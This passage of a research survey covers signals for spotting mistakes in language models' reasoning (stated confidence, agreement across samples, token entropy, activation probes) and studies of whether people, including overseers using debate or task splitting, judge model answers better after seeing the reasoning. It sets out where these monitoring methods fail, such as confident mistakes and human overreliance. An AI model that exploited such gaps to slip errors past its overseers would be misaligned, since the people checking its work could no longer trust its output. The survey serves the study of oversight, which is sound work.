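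The researchers also asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 9 each time they reached an answer. These ratings were only weakly related to whether the model then stopped, with a rank correlation of 0.15 across all traces and 0.22 within a trace. Because a trace has many intermediate answers but only one final answer, even a perfect relationship would have given correlations of just under 0.6.

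Cheng and colleagues then found a direction in the models' activations that separated high stated confidence from low. Pushing the activations towards high confidence after an intermediate answer shortened the trace by about 1,300 tokens and removed about four repetitions of the answer, with little loss of accuracy. Pushing from the start of the trace also made the wording more confident, again at similar accuracy. The amount of doubt in the text can therefore change considerably while the answers remain about as reliable, so a reader can't apply the same standard to two models with different hedging habits. Li and colleagues warn that summaries can drop hedging, so a reader who has only a summary may see no doubt at all.

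Within a single model, however, these habits help predict mistakes. Subhnil and colleagues trained a classifier on 11 features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, where the final answer appeared, and the number of sentences. The traces came from the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, working on hard mathematics problems. Without checking any calculations, the classifier predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one.

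Trace length predicts mistakes, but it is hard to interpret. A long trace may mean that the model is making no progress, that it is checking its work carefully, or just that the problem needs many steps.

### Agreement across samples

Another approach is to ask the same model the same question several times and see how often its answers agree. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, measure agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. If all ten answers to the car problem are 45 km/h, the score is 1. The score is 0.53 if nine are 45 and one is 40, and 0 if the answers split evenly between the two.

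Agreement among samples can be a strong signal, as it was for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the GPQA test described earlier. But Shukla and colleagues warn that the samples may all share the same misconception. In the car problem, samples that all answered 45 would get a perfect agreement score. They propose combining agreement with checks on each step and on whether the answer follows from the steps. They have specified a test of the combined score but have not yet reported results.

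### Uncertainty in each token

A model's probabilities contain more information than its words. Before it writes each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and the entropy of these probabilities measures how widely they are spread:

H = −Σ p ln p

If one token has a probability of 97% and three others have 1% each, the entropy is 0.17 nats. If all four have 25%, it is 1.39 nats. The text may look the same in both cases because it shows only the chosen token.

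Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, used three measures to record how uncertainty changes along a trace. The first was entropy. The second was p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token, and it is highest when p is one half. The third was how much that probability would change if the model's parameters changed slightly, which they used to estimate how firmly the training data support a prediction.

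They calculated the three measures for the next token and for the model's final answer, giving six curves per trace. They summarised each curve by its averages over the early, middle and late parts of the trace, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. A simple classifier used these 30 numbers to predict whether the final answer was right. They tested it on GSM8K and ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems.

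| Model | Parameters | AUROC on GSM8K | AUROC on ProntoQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.783 | 0.799 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 0.758 | 0.550 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.807 | 0.519 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill | 1.5 billion | 0.786 | 0.672 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.6 billion | 0.727 | 0.657 |

The best result was 0.807, for Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K, but the same model's curves predicted almost nothing on ProntoQA. For Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, the method beat the 0.702 reached by an earlier method that analyses the model's internal circuits.

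Wrong traces usually had higher uncertainty throughout, and their uncertainty fell less as the trace went on. Some other patterns differed between kinds of model. In Llama 3.1, the uncertainty curves were closer to a straight line for correct traces, while in the reasoning models they were straighter for wrong ones. A developer may therefore need to refit the classifier for each model.

The classifier reached an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K using only the first 300 tokens of the trace. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that a system could use the classifier to abandon a bad attempt early and start again. But some models solve grade-school problems in a few hundred tokens, so the first 300 may be most of the trace. When the trace is much longer, the model may not have made its mistake by then, so the classifier may be detecting that the question is hard.

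### Attention and probes

Other researchers have looked for signs of a mistake in a model's attention, which determines how much each new token draws on earlier ones. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined models' attention to their traces as they wrote their final answers. Attention usually moved steadily from the start of the trace to the end and often returned to a few key steps when the solution was correct, but was more scattered when it was wrong.

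Three annotators looked for this orderly pattern in 200 randomly chosen GSM8K solutions by a model with 8 billion parameters, and all three agreed on 197 of them. Among those 197, the pattern was present in 159 of the 171 right solutions but only 3 of the 26 wrong ones, so treating its absence as a sign of a mistake would give a balanced accuracy of 0.91. However, this result comes from one small model on easy problems, with few wrong solutions. Pushing models towards the pattern raised accuracy by at most 2.6%.

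A probe can also learn to predict from a model's activations whether an answer is correct. The attention probe in *Reasoning Theater* instead predicted which answer the model would choose. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that correctness probes could predict whether a model's intermediate answers were right. The models made poor use of the information in their activations, often checking further after reaching a right answer with high confidence. Using the probe to stop them early saved many tokens.

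In October 2026, Subhnil and colleagues compared a correctness probe with their classifier based on 11 features of the text. The probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both sizes of Qwen3, only 0.03 to 0.04 higher than the classifier's. They had decided in advance that an improvement of less than 0.05 would not count as evidence that the probe was using information in the activations. But adding the probe's score to the text features improved predictions, so the two signals are not identical.

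They also tested which mistakes the probe missed, counting a wrong trace as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being right. They restarted each wrong trace from many points and counted how often the model then reached the right answer. If the rate was 10% or lower at one point and at every later point, they treated the right answer as out of reach from that point on.

| Kind of wrong trace | When the right answer was within reach | Share missed by the probe (larger model) |
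| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem too hard | Never | Within two points of 81% |
| One fatal step | Until that step | 81% |
| Near miss | To the end | 47% |

Near misses were the least common kind, so the probe failed to catch most of the wrong traces. It could still have an AUROC of 0.81 and good calibration because most of the model's answers were right. A calibrated probe may therefore often give a wrong answer a score above 50% and still rank it below most right ones. A user could catch more mistakes by raising the cutoff, but would also get more false alarms.

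The probe may do better on near misses because a model that could still end up right or wrong looks unsettled, while one that has followed a false step to its conclusion does not. However, a second probe, trained differently on the same activations, reversed the ranking, scoring traces with a fatal step lower than near misses. The activations therefore contain some information about the kind of failure, but how a probe scores each kind depends on its training.

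### Hard questions and bad reasoning

A predictor may do well because it recognises hard questions, even if it can't tell good reasoning from bad. Suppose a model answers 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, ten times each. It is right 90% of the time on the easy questions and 40% of the time on the hard ones. A predictor that gives every easy question a high score and every hard question a low one, without reading any trace, gets the following results:

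| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy questions (high score) | 450 | 50 |
| Hard questions (low score) | 200 | 300 |

A score that is the same for every trace of a question has an AUROC of 0.77, equal to the text classifier's for the larger Qwen3 model. But if we compare only right and wrong answers to the same question, every pair is a tie and the score's AUROC is 0.5, so it can't help a user choose between two traces for one question.

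Researchers can test this by giving one predictor only the question and another both the question and the trace. The difference between their scores shows how much the trace adds. They can also collect several traces for each question and check whether the second predictor ranks traces that reach right answers above those that reach wrong ones.

Grünefeld and colleagues used one trace per question and mainly compared their measure with other measures of uncertainty, so we can't tell from their results how much of the 0.807 comes from the reasoning. Some of it may come from how hard the questions were for the model. Ballon and colleagues found a steady gap in confidence between right and wrong answers on GPQA-Diamond, which we would expect if the gap mostly reflected that difficulty.

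Subhnil and colleagues trained and tested a probe on different problems, but this doesn't remove the confound, because a probe can learn what hard problems look like in general. They also tried to control for difficulty, length, the position of the answer and the model's initial chance of success. With these controls, traces with a fatal step were still 12.5 percentage points more likely to be missed than near misses in the larger model. In the smaller model the difference was 3.7 points, below the 8-point minimum they had set.

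*How much does a reasoning summary reveal?* by Algaba, Carlon and colleagues (2026) is the most direct study of what traces add. According to Yeadon and colleagues, it found that how much summaries and traces improved predictions of correctness depended substantially on how strong the reader was and whether the reader could see the prompt. Yeadon and colleagues add that such predictions may rely on how difficult the question is, so in their own experiments they kept each trace fixed and changed only what the monitor knew about the answer.

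Collecting several traces per question can still mislead researchers if they treat each result as certain. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues give the example of asking a model for a random number from 1 to 100 and predicting whether it will be 50 or less. A single run can't show whether the model favours low numbers, so they recommend running the model many times from the same point and using the distribution of results as the label.

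The same method can separate the effect of the reasoning from the difficulty of the question. If the success rate drops partway through a trace, as it does after the false step about the car's speed, that suggests the reasoning caused the drop. A predictor that only recognises hard questions would give the same score before and after the drop.

The confound doesn't matter to a user who only wants to know which answers to double-check, because the difficulty of the question is reasonable evidence for that. But a high score doesn't show that anything has examined the argument.

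### Confident mistakes

All these signals depend on the model being at least somewhat uncertain when it makes a mistake. Suppose a model has learned the wrong half-life for fluorine-18. It may give the token "68" a probability of 97%, state high confidence, express no doubt and give the same figure in all ten of ten samples. A correctness probe would also have little evidence of the mistake, because the activations could look much like those for a fact the model has learned correctly.

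Grünefeld and colleagues also found that their models were less certain while writing wrong traces, but that the measure based on small changes to the parameters was lower for wrong final answers than for right ones. They interpret this to mean that the wrong answers were closer to what the models had seen in training. Training data can therefore make a wrong answer look well supported.

A model can also give an answer when it has no firm belief. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often this happens. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the "hallucination rate" is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. The rate is 100% for a model that never declines and 0% for one that declines every question it would otherwise get wrong.

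Suppose two models each answer 100 out of 200 questions correctly. The first has a rate of 59%, so it gives wrong answers to 59 of the remaining 100 questions, and 37% of all its answers are wrong. The second has a rate of 4%, so it gives only four wrong answers, about 4% of all its answers. The second model is far better at selective answering, even though both give the same number of correct answers.

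These rates don't distinguish guesses from false beliefs, since both produce a wrong answer where the model could have declined. They also don't show whether the traces contained any doubt. When a model guesses, its answers may vary across samples or its probabilities may be spread out, and a user could detect that even if the final answer sounds certain. The user needs a source outside the model to catch a false belief.

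### A probability of error and a finding of error

An overseer can use a score to decide which answers to check first. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a predictor flags 60% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. It flags 120 wrong answers and 160 right ones. An expert who checks all 280 will find 120 mistakes, more than twice the 56 or so in a random selection of the same size. However, 57% of the flagged answers are right, and 80 wrong answers remain among the 720 unchecked ones.

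A finding identifies what is wrong, for example "the car spends twice as long at the lower speed, so a plain average is invalid." An expert can check that claim and act on it, but can't tell what to correct from "this answer has a 43% chance of being wrong." The signals described above produce probabilities, and researchers have had much less success turning them into findings.

Grünefeld and colleagues describe a die-rolling problem that asked how much more likely one event was than another. The model correctly calculated probabilities of 50% and 25%. It then took the question to be about their ratio and answered 200%, but the reference answer was the difference, 25%. Uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times the local average when the model chose the ratio. But it also peaked at many other points, and the largest peaks were at the opening of the trace and the heading of the final answer, where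 there was no reasoning to check. A reader who didn't already know about the mistake would have had many peaks to check.

Subhnil and colleagues tested this more systematically by training probes to find the fatal step, after which the model could no longer recover. They compared the probes with a rule that ignores the trace's content and always guesses a step a fixed fraction of the way through. Fatal steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through the smaller model's traces, so the rule might guess step 14 of a 21-step trace. They counted a guess as correct if it was within two steps of the fatal one.

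On 2,289 of the smaller model's traces, a probe trained specifically to find the fatal step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. The average of five probes beat it under one of two training set-ups. For the larger model, the researchers tried only one kind of probe, and it did worse than the rule every time. The activations may still contain the fatal step's location. The researchers think the main obstacle is their labels, which are based on only 4 to 16 restarts from each point and may be too noisy to show a small improvement.

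Restarting the model from different points located the fatal step much better. A search that tested an average of 6.6 points per trace came within two steps of it 80.4% of the time, but this figure overstates the method's accuracy because the search used the same restarts that had defined the fatal steps. Like step labels from continuations, the method also needs a reference answer.

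## Do people judge answers better when they see the reasoning?

After a score flags an answer, someone still has to read the reasoning and find the mistake. In controlled studies, people who saw a model's reasoning usually trusted the model more but became little or no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They did well mainly when the reasoning was a few steps long and the error contradicted something on the page.

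### How trust can rise without better judgement

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting an AI system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Suppose a reader accepts 60% of a model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and that after seeing the model's reasoning, the reader accepts 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
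| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers accepted | 60% | 80% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40% | 60% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Judgements correct if half the answers are right | 60% | 60% |
| Judgements correct if nine in ten are right | 60% | 76% |

This reader trusts the model more but is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, the extra trust makes the reader's judgments more accurate overall, but accepting every answer without reading it would be more accurate still. Researchers can detect the problem only if they score the reader's judgments of right and wrong answers separately.

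*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measured how people's accuracy changed when they saw a model's two most likely answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on questions it got wrong. The paper treats this difference as a sign of overreliance, although seeing the suggestions didn't make people less accurate on the questions the model got wrong.

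### Answers the reader can't check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested high-school graduates who had studied the subject but could not easily solve the problems themselves. Each participant saw eight answers by DeepSeek-R1 to questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants earned a fixed $3 plus $0.25 for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

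Five groups of 25 people saw the question and the answer. One group saw nothing else. Another also saw R1's raw trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The other two groups saw an explanation that another model had written afterwards, which argued for the answer in one group and gave arguments on both sides in the other.

| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
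| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who read the trace accepted more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones, so they judged as accurately overall as people who read the two-sided explanation. Only the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers. The paper concludes that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only the two-sided explanation improves judgement, but its figures support a milder conclusion.

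The study was too small to establish that any format helped. Each group made about 200 judgements, so the 6.6-point gap in accuracy between the group that saw the trace and the group that saw only the answer has a standard error of about 5 points. Even the best groups were not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers showed every participant the model's answer and asked whether the accompanying text helped them understand how the model reached it. Participants said yes for 56.5% of the raw traces and 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, even though the explanations played no part in producing the answers.

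This feeling of understanding was associated with accepting the answer. Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not. However, they judged only 55.8% of answers correctly when they found the trace helpful, compared with 66.7% when they did not. The difference in accuracy arises partly because more of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so rejecting them was more often correct.

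### Solving problems with a model's help

People often use a model to work out their own answers. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing the model's reasoning helps. The researchers gave 559 US adults ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and required them to consult a model on each problem before answering. They chose the problems so that the model was right on only five.

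| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 187 | 189 | 183 |
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the model (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| AUROC of confidence in their own answers | 0.586 | 0.587 | 0.562 |

The groups did not differ significantly in AUROC, which here measures how well participants' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. The fairest comparison is between the answer-only and summary groups, because both used GPT-5. The summary raised trust but did not improve participants' scores or their ability to tell which of their answers were right.

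The full trace lowered scores by 0.72 problems, about half a standard deviation. This result is harder to interpret. GPT-5's full traces aren't available, so this group used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, and had to press a button to see its final answer. Both models scored five out of ten on the chosen problems, but they may have differed in how they wrote and which mistakes they made.

Participants believed they could follow the reasoning to the model's answer. They rated how well the two matched at 81 out of 100 for full traces and 77 for summaries. Both groups found the system more interesting and exciting to use than the answer-only group did, and people who enjoyed it more tended to overestimate their scores more. Trust did not predict overestimation once the researchers accounted for enjoyment.

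People varied widely in how they used the reasoning. In the full-trace group, 35.3% relied mainly on the model for answers, and 20.8% worked out an answer first and then compared it with the model's reasoning. In the summary group, 27.5% relied mainly on the model, and 28.6% worked out an answer first. One participant in the summary group kept their own answer whenever the model's reasoning didn't persuade them. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that systems should ask users for their own thoughts before showing them the model's reasoning.

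### When the reader knows something the model doesn't

Visible reasoning sways people even after they have committed to an answer. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to play hiring managers. Participants decided on each candidate, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro with no, brief or extensive reasoning, and then decided again. They earned money for each correct decision.

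For the first 20 candidates, both the participant and the model had ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which counted for more than either education or experience in the formula that determined the right decision. The researchers told participants that the model didn't have this rating. If a candidate scored 4 out of 5 for education and experience but 1 for fit, the model might recommend hiring, and the participant would have good reason to overrule it.

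With this extra knowledge, participants agreed with the model 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw brief reasoning and 81.7% when they saw extensive reasoning. Their accuracy improved from the first half to the second by 18.2, 16.2 and 15.0 percentage points respectively. Participants improved by two or three points less when they saw reasoning, so they still used most of what they knew, and "crowds out" is a strong term for that difference.

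Some of that loss may also come from a higher starting point, since Chen, Gao and Liang report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half. The change in agreement is better evidence that reasoning made people too deferential. When participants learned something the model didn't know, their agreement with it fell by 11.5 points if they saw no reasoning and about 9 points if they did. The experiment did not test how well they understood the reasoning.

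### Do readers notice a flaw?

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, gave 68 people six factual questions with a model's answers. For each question, the researchers prepared a sound rationale and one with a planted flaw. Some rationales ended with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The model correctly answered no, but the flawed rationale placed Miami in California. Overall, participants accepted 94% of answers with a sound rationale and 86% with a flawed one, and their trust in the information fell from 4.09 to 3.81 out of 5. The closing sentence had a larger effect on acceptance. Participants accepted 96% of answers when it expressed confidence and 84% when it expressed doubt.

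Accepting the answer about Miami was the right decision even though the rationale was flawed. The study therefore measures how much flawed reasoning discourages readers from accepting an answer, but provides little evidence about whether they can tell a wrong answer from a right one. Participants' comments suggest that they followed the reasoning, since several noticed when it conflicted with the answer.

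Readers can be very good at finding flaws under favourable conditions. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people in university classes and showed them GPT-5 solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems. The solutions averaged about four steps, and some contained one planted error. When the solutions used plain step-by-step reasoning, participants named the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in only 7.7% of the sound solutions.

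The most popular format, which set out a plan and then followed it, did much worse, at 57.1% and 19.2%. Each percentage comes from a few dozen judgements at most, so the exact differences are uncertain. Even so, people can prefer a format that doesn't help them find errors. This is a reason for caution about results such as those in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026), where people rated a format with separate, linked steps as more useful and easier to use.

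Participants could also find a planted error without agreeing on how the argument worked. In a separate task, Lim and colleagues asked which step led most directly to the answer. Agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the six formats, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The planted errors were wrong calculations, or premises that contradicted the problem or an earlier step, so participants had all the information they needed to find them. A wrong half-life for fluorine-18 would be harder to catch because it would not contradict anything on the page.

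### How people check a long trace

Readers can easily reread a four-step solution in full, but with a long trace they have to choose where to look. For *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users about how they diagnose errors. Some started with the model's plan and others with its key assumptions or results. One looked for repetition as a sign that the model was having trouble.

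Many people found the traces too long and repetitive to keep in mind. When a model corrected itself or changed direction, they could no longer tell which premises supported a conclusion. To check whether a step was true, they searched the web or compared it with what they already knew.

One trace concerned the baseball player who drew the most walks for the New York Yankees in 1977. DeepSeek-R1 gave some statistics from memory and marked them as uncertain. Later steps used them as facts, although the model had found no new evidence. A reader who started near the end would not see that the statistics had been marked as uncertain.

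A doctoral student who knew little about baseball noticed this change using ReasonDiag, a tool that links each step to its premises and flags possible errors. The student followed the links from the answer back to the uncertain recollection. In another case, a mathematics student traced a wrong answer through a 97-step calculation to a subtraction in which the model wrote that it would borrow from the thousands digit but never reduced that digit.

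The tool's automatic flags still leave readers with much to check. On 13 labelled traces, they caught 80.1% of the false sentences, but only 30.6% of the flagged sentences were false. Sixteen users rated the tool 6.0 out of 7 for helping them judge correctness. None of them worked with the plain text for comparison, so the ratings don't show that the tool made their judgments more accurate.

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated R1's raw traces as the hardest to understand and the most mentally demanding, and found summaries easier. Yet people in the LSAT study who saw the full trace reported no greater workload than the other groups, perhaps because many of them skimmed it or accepted the model's answer.

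### Explanations and evidence

People turn to outside sources when they check a trace, so providing those sources may help more than providing more reasoning. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared passages retrieved from a document with explanations written by a model. Both helped people check answers faster without reducing their overall accuracy, but people who saw explanations accepted more answers and missed more of the model's errors. In a fact-checking experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), Warren and colleagues also found that accessible evidence played a central role.

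However, a citation can be persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), access to a model raised 46 physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Both this improvement and the false reliance depended on whether the model's advice came with a supporting citation.

| | No citation | Citation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician was wrong and adopted the model's correct advice | 34% | 77% |
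| Physician was right and resisted the model's wrong advice | 92% | 35% |

Advice with citations may have differed from advice without them in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole effect. A citation plausibly makes advice seem more authoritative even if nobody opens it. But when the passage itself is on the screen, the reader can compare it with the model's claim.

### Does expertise change the result?

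Expertise reduces overreliance but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment measured deference to a suggested answer and did not test reasoning traces.

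Explanations may not help experts much either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. People also defer more to an output when it is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. A specialist working at the limit of their knowledge may therefore behave more like a lay reader.

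Palod's exam study allows a rough comparison between knowing the answer and seeing the reasoning. Among participants who said they knew the answer to a question immediately, those who saw only the model's answer judged it correctly 80.0% of the time, compared with 63.6% for those who also saw the trace. Among participants who said they could not solve the question, the figures were 46.7% without the trace and 58.9% with it. The trace seemed to help these participants, but they still judged answers much less accurately than those who said they knew the answer and saw no trace. These subgroups are small, and participants rated their own knowledge.

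Chen, Gao and Liang point out that experts might trust their own knowledge more than the study's participants did, or might find the model's reasoning more convincing because it uses technical language from their field.

Lay participants can reasonably stand in for experts in one respect, because both may face answers they can't readily verify. But Palod and colleagues expected their study to take 20 minutes, or about two and a half minutes per problem. A specialist reviewing important work could spend days on it, repeat the calculations and consult colleagues, so an accuracy of 60% is weak evidence of how well the specialist would do.

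Long expert work also has difficulties that short tasks lack. The 13 traces that Chen, Sritharan and colleagues labelled averaged 156 sentences, compared with about four steps in Lim's experiment. Even annotators of the physics solutions often disagreed about which step was the first false one. Experts probably also tend to trust answers that look well supported, since citations swayed practising physicians whether the advice was right or wrong. A direct test would give specialists long traces from their own field, some ending in wrong answers, and compare their judgements with those of specialists who saw only the answers.

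## How can expert-level work be overseen when the overseer knows less?

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a less capable overseer reliably supervise a more capable system. The main proposals have models argue against each other, split the work into parts the overseer can check, or train models to show their work in a form that less capable readers can follow. Each reduces how much the overseer has to know, but the overseer still has to settle some points without the model's help.

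### Testing an overseer against experts

Researchers can score an overseer's judgements only if somebody knows the right answers. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a design called sandwiching, based on a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. It uses a task on which the model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without help from experts or anything experts have written, and the experts then mark the results. This puts the non-experts in the position everyone would be in with a model that outperformed all humans, except that the experts can catch their mistakes.

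Bowman and colleagues tried a simpler version, in which people chatted with a model and an answer key replaced the experts. They used two tests, MMLU and QuALITY. The QuALITY questions are about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes for each question.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
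| Model, best of 20 reasoning samples | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than either could alone, but this may not show successful oversight. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations and found that on MMLU, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model, and participants did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

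The published figures fit that explanation. Suppose people know the answers to a share k of the MMLU questions and guess among four options on the rest. Their score of 57.2% then implies k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.572, so k is about 0.43. If they accept the model's answer on the remaining 57%, and it is right on 57.2% of those, their total is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756, within 0.2 percentage points of the 75.4% observed. The calculation is crude, since people half-know many things and the model may do worse on questions that people find hard, but it shows that a team can score higher than either member without anyone checking the model's work. A better model would raise the team's score, but the person would still accept every mistake it made on questions they couldn't answer.

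On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy. Participants could check the model's answers by asking for a quotation and searching the story for it. The same calculation predicts 72% accuracy on QuALITY, below the 76.8% observed.

Even so, participants were overconfident. When a group's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Each group also had only four people, after the researchers excluded one person from each who did better alone than the model. And participants saw the correct answer after every question, which a real overseer would not.

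### Judges who already believe the model

Recchia and colleagues then ran a harder test, in which 106 freelancers worked through 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants estimated the probability of each option, read GPT-4's answer, spent about 20 minutes researching online and gave a final estimate. The researchers had told them that the model was usually but not always right. Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

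GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants scored 73% with the research questions and 74% without them, so they would have done slightly better by accepting every answer. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer whether it was right or wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. One participant found nothing that disputed a wrong answer and could only conclude that the AI was correct.

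Finding no evidence against an answer should raise an expert's confidence in it more than a lay reader's. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a search never turns up evidence against a right answer. A lay reader who would find evidence against a wrong answer 20% of the time, and finds none, should raise the estimate to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 79%. An expert who would find it 90% of the time, and also finds none, should raise it to 97%. Participants seem to have treated their own searches more like the expert's.

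The experiment tested only simple help for lay judges. Recchia and colleagues caution that stronger methods, debate among them, might hold up better.

### Why lying might be harder than refuting

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than either picks a winner. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. A debater with a false case has to defend every part of it, while the opponent only has to expose one flaw.

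The judge may then have very little to check. Suppose a debater presents a derivation of 1,024 steps. The opponent says which half contains the error, then which quarter, and so on. After ten rounds they disagree about a single step, and the judge has to assess only that one.

In the fluorine-18 example, an opponent who knew the right half-life would point out the wrong one. With one debater saying 68 and the other 110, the judge would still have to check a table of isotopes to decide between them. In the car problem, no table would help, and the judge has to understand why the time spent at each speed matters. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one. It also cites evidence that even trained judges make errors in statistical reasoning and give too much weight to the first figure they hear.

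The opponent also has to know about the flaw. If both debaters are copies of a model that learned the wrong half-life, neither will dispute it. A long argument may also contain an error that both debaters suspect but neither can locate.

### How debate has done in tests

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested whether debate could correct judges' existing beliefs, using 507 people and a range of language models. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, brought no such improvement. When the researchers pooled several people's judgments by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

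This is good evidence that people can learn something true from an argument between models, but the judges were still wrong about two claims in five. Weaker language models would do most of the judging in practice, and in most settings debate brought them no comparable gain. In some settings it made them less accurate.

Results also depend on whether the judge lacks information or ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that earlier experiments often withheld a decisive piece of evidence from the judge. If that evidence is a passage only the debaters can read, they can settle the question by quoting it. Later tests on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem but was less able than the debaters, found smaller gains over consultancy. The 2026 paper studies code and abstract puzzles. One model proposes an answer, a critic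 decides whether to agree, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is right. Debate helped, but in both subjects a program or an answer key can establish the truth.

The choice of comparison can make debate look better than it is. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. In many studies of consultancy, the model has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it scores 50%. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it believes, and the same judge scores 90%. A debate that brought judges to 76% would therefore beat standard consultancy but do worse than open consultancy. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a leading model.

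### Splitting the work into parts

An overseer who can't judge a whole answer may be able to judge its pieces. Participants in the study by Bowman and colleagues learned to ask the model for separate facts and definitions before asking for help with the question, so that a wrong overall answer wouldn't influence them. Some asked the model whether each answer option was true or false, using a new conversation for each, and looked for inconsistencies. Participants came to trust the model's facts more than its long chains of reasoning.

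But an argument can fail even when each of its parts is true. The faulty trace in the car problem gave both speeds and their mean correctly, so an overseer who checked these three statements one at a time would approve them all. The mistake is treating that mean as the average speed, and somebody has to know enough to add that step to the list of things to check.

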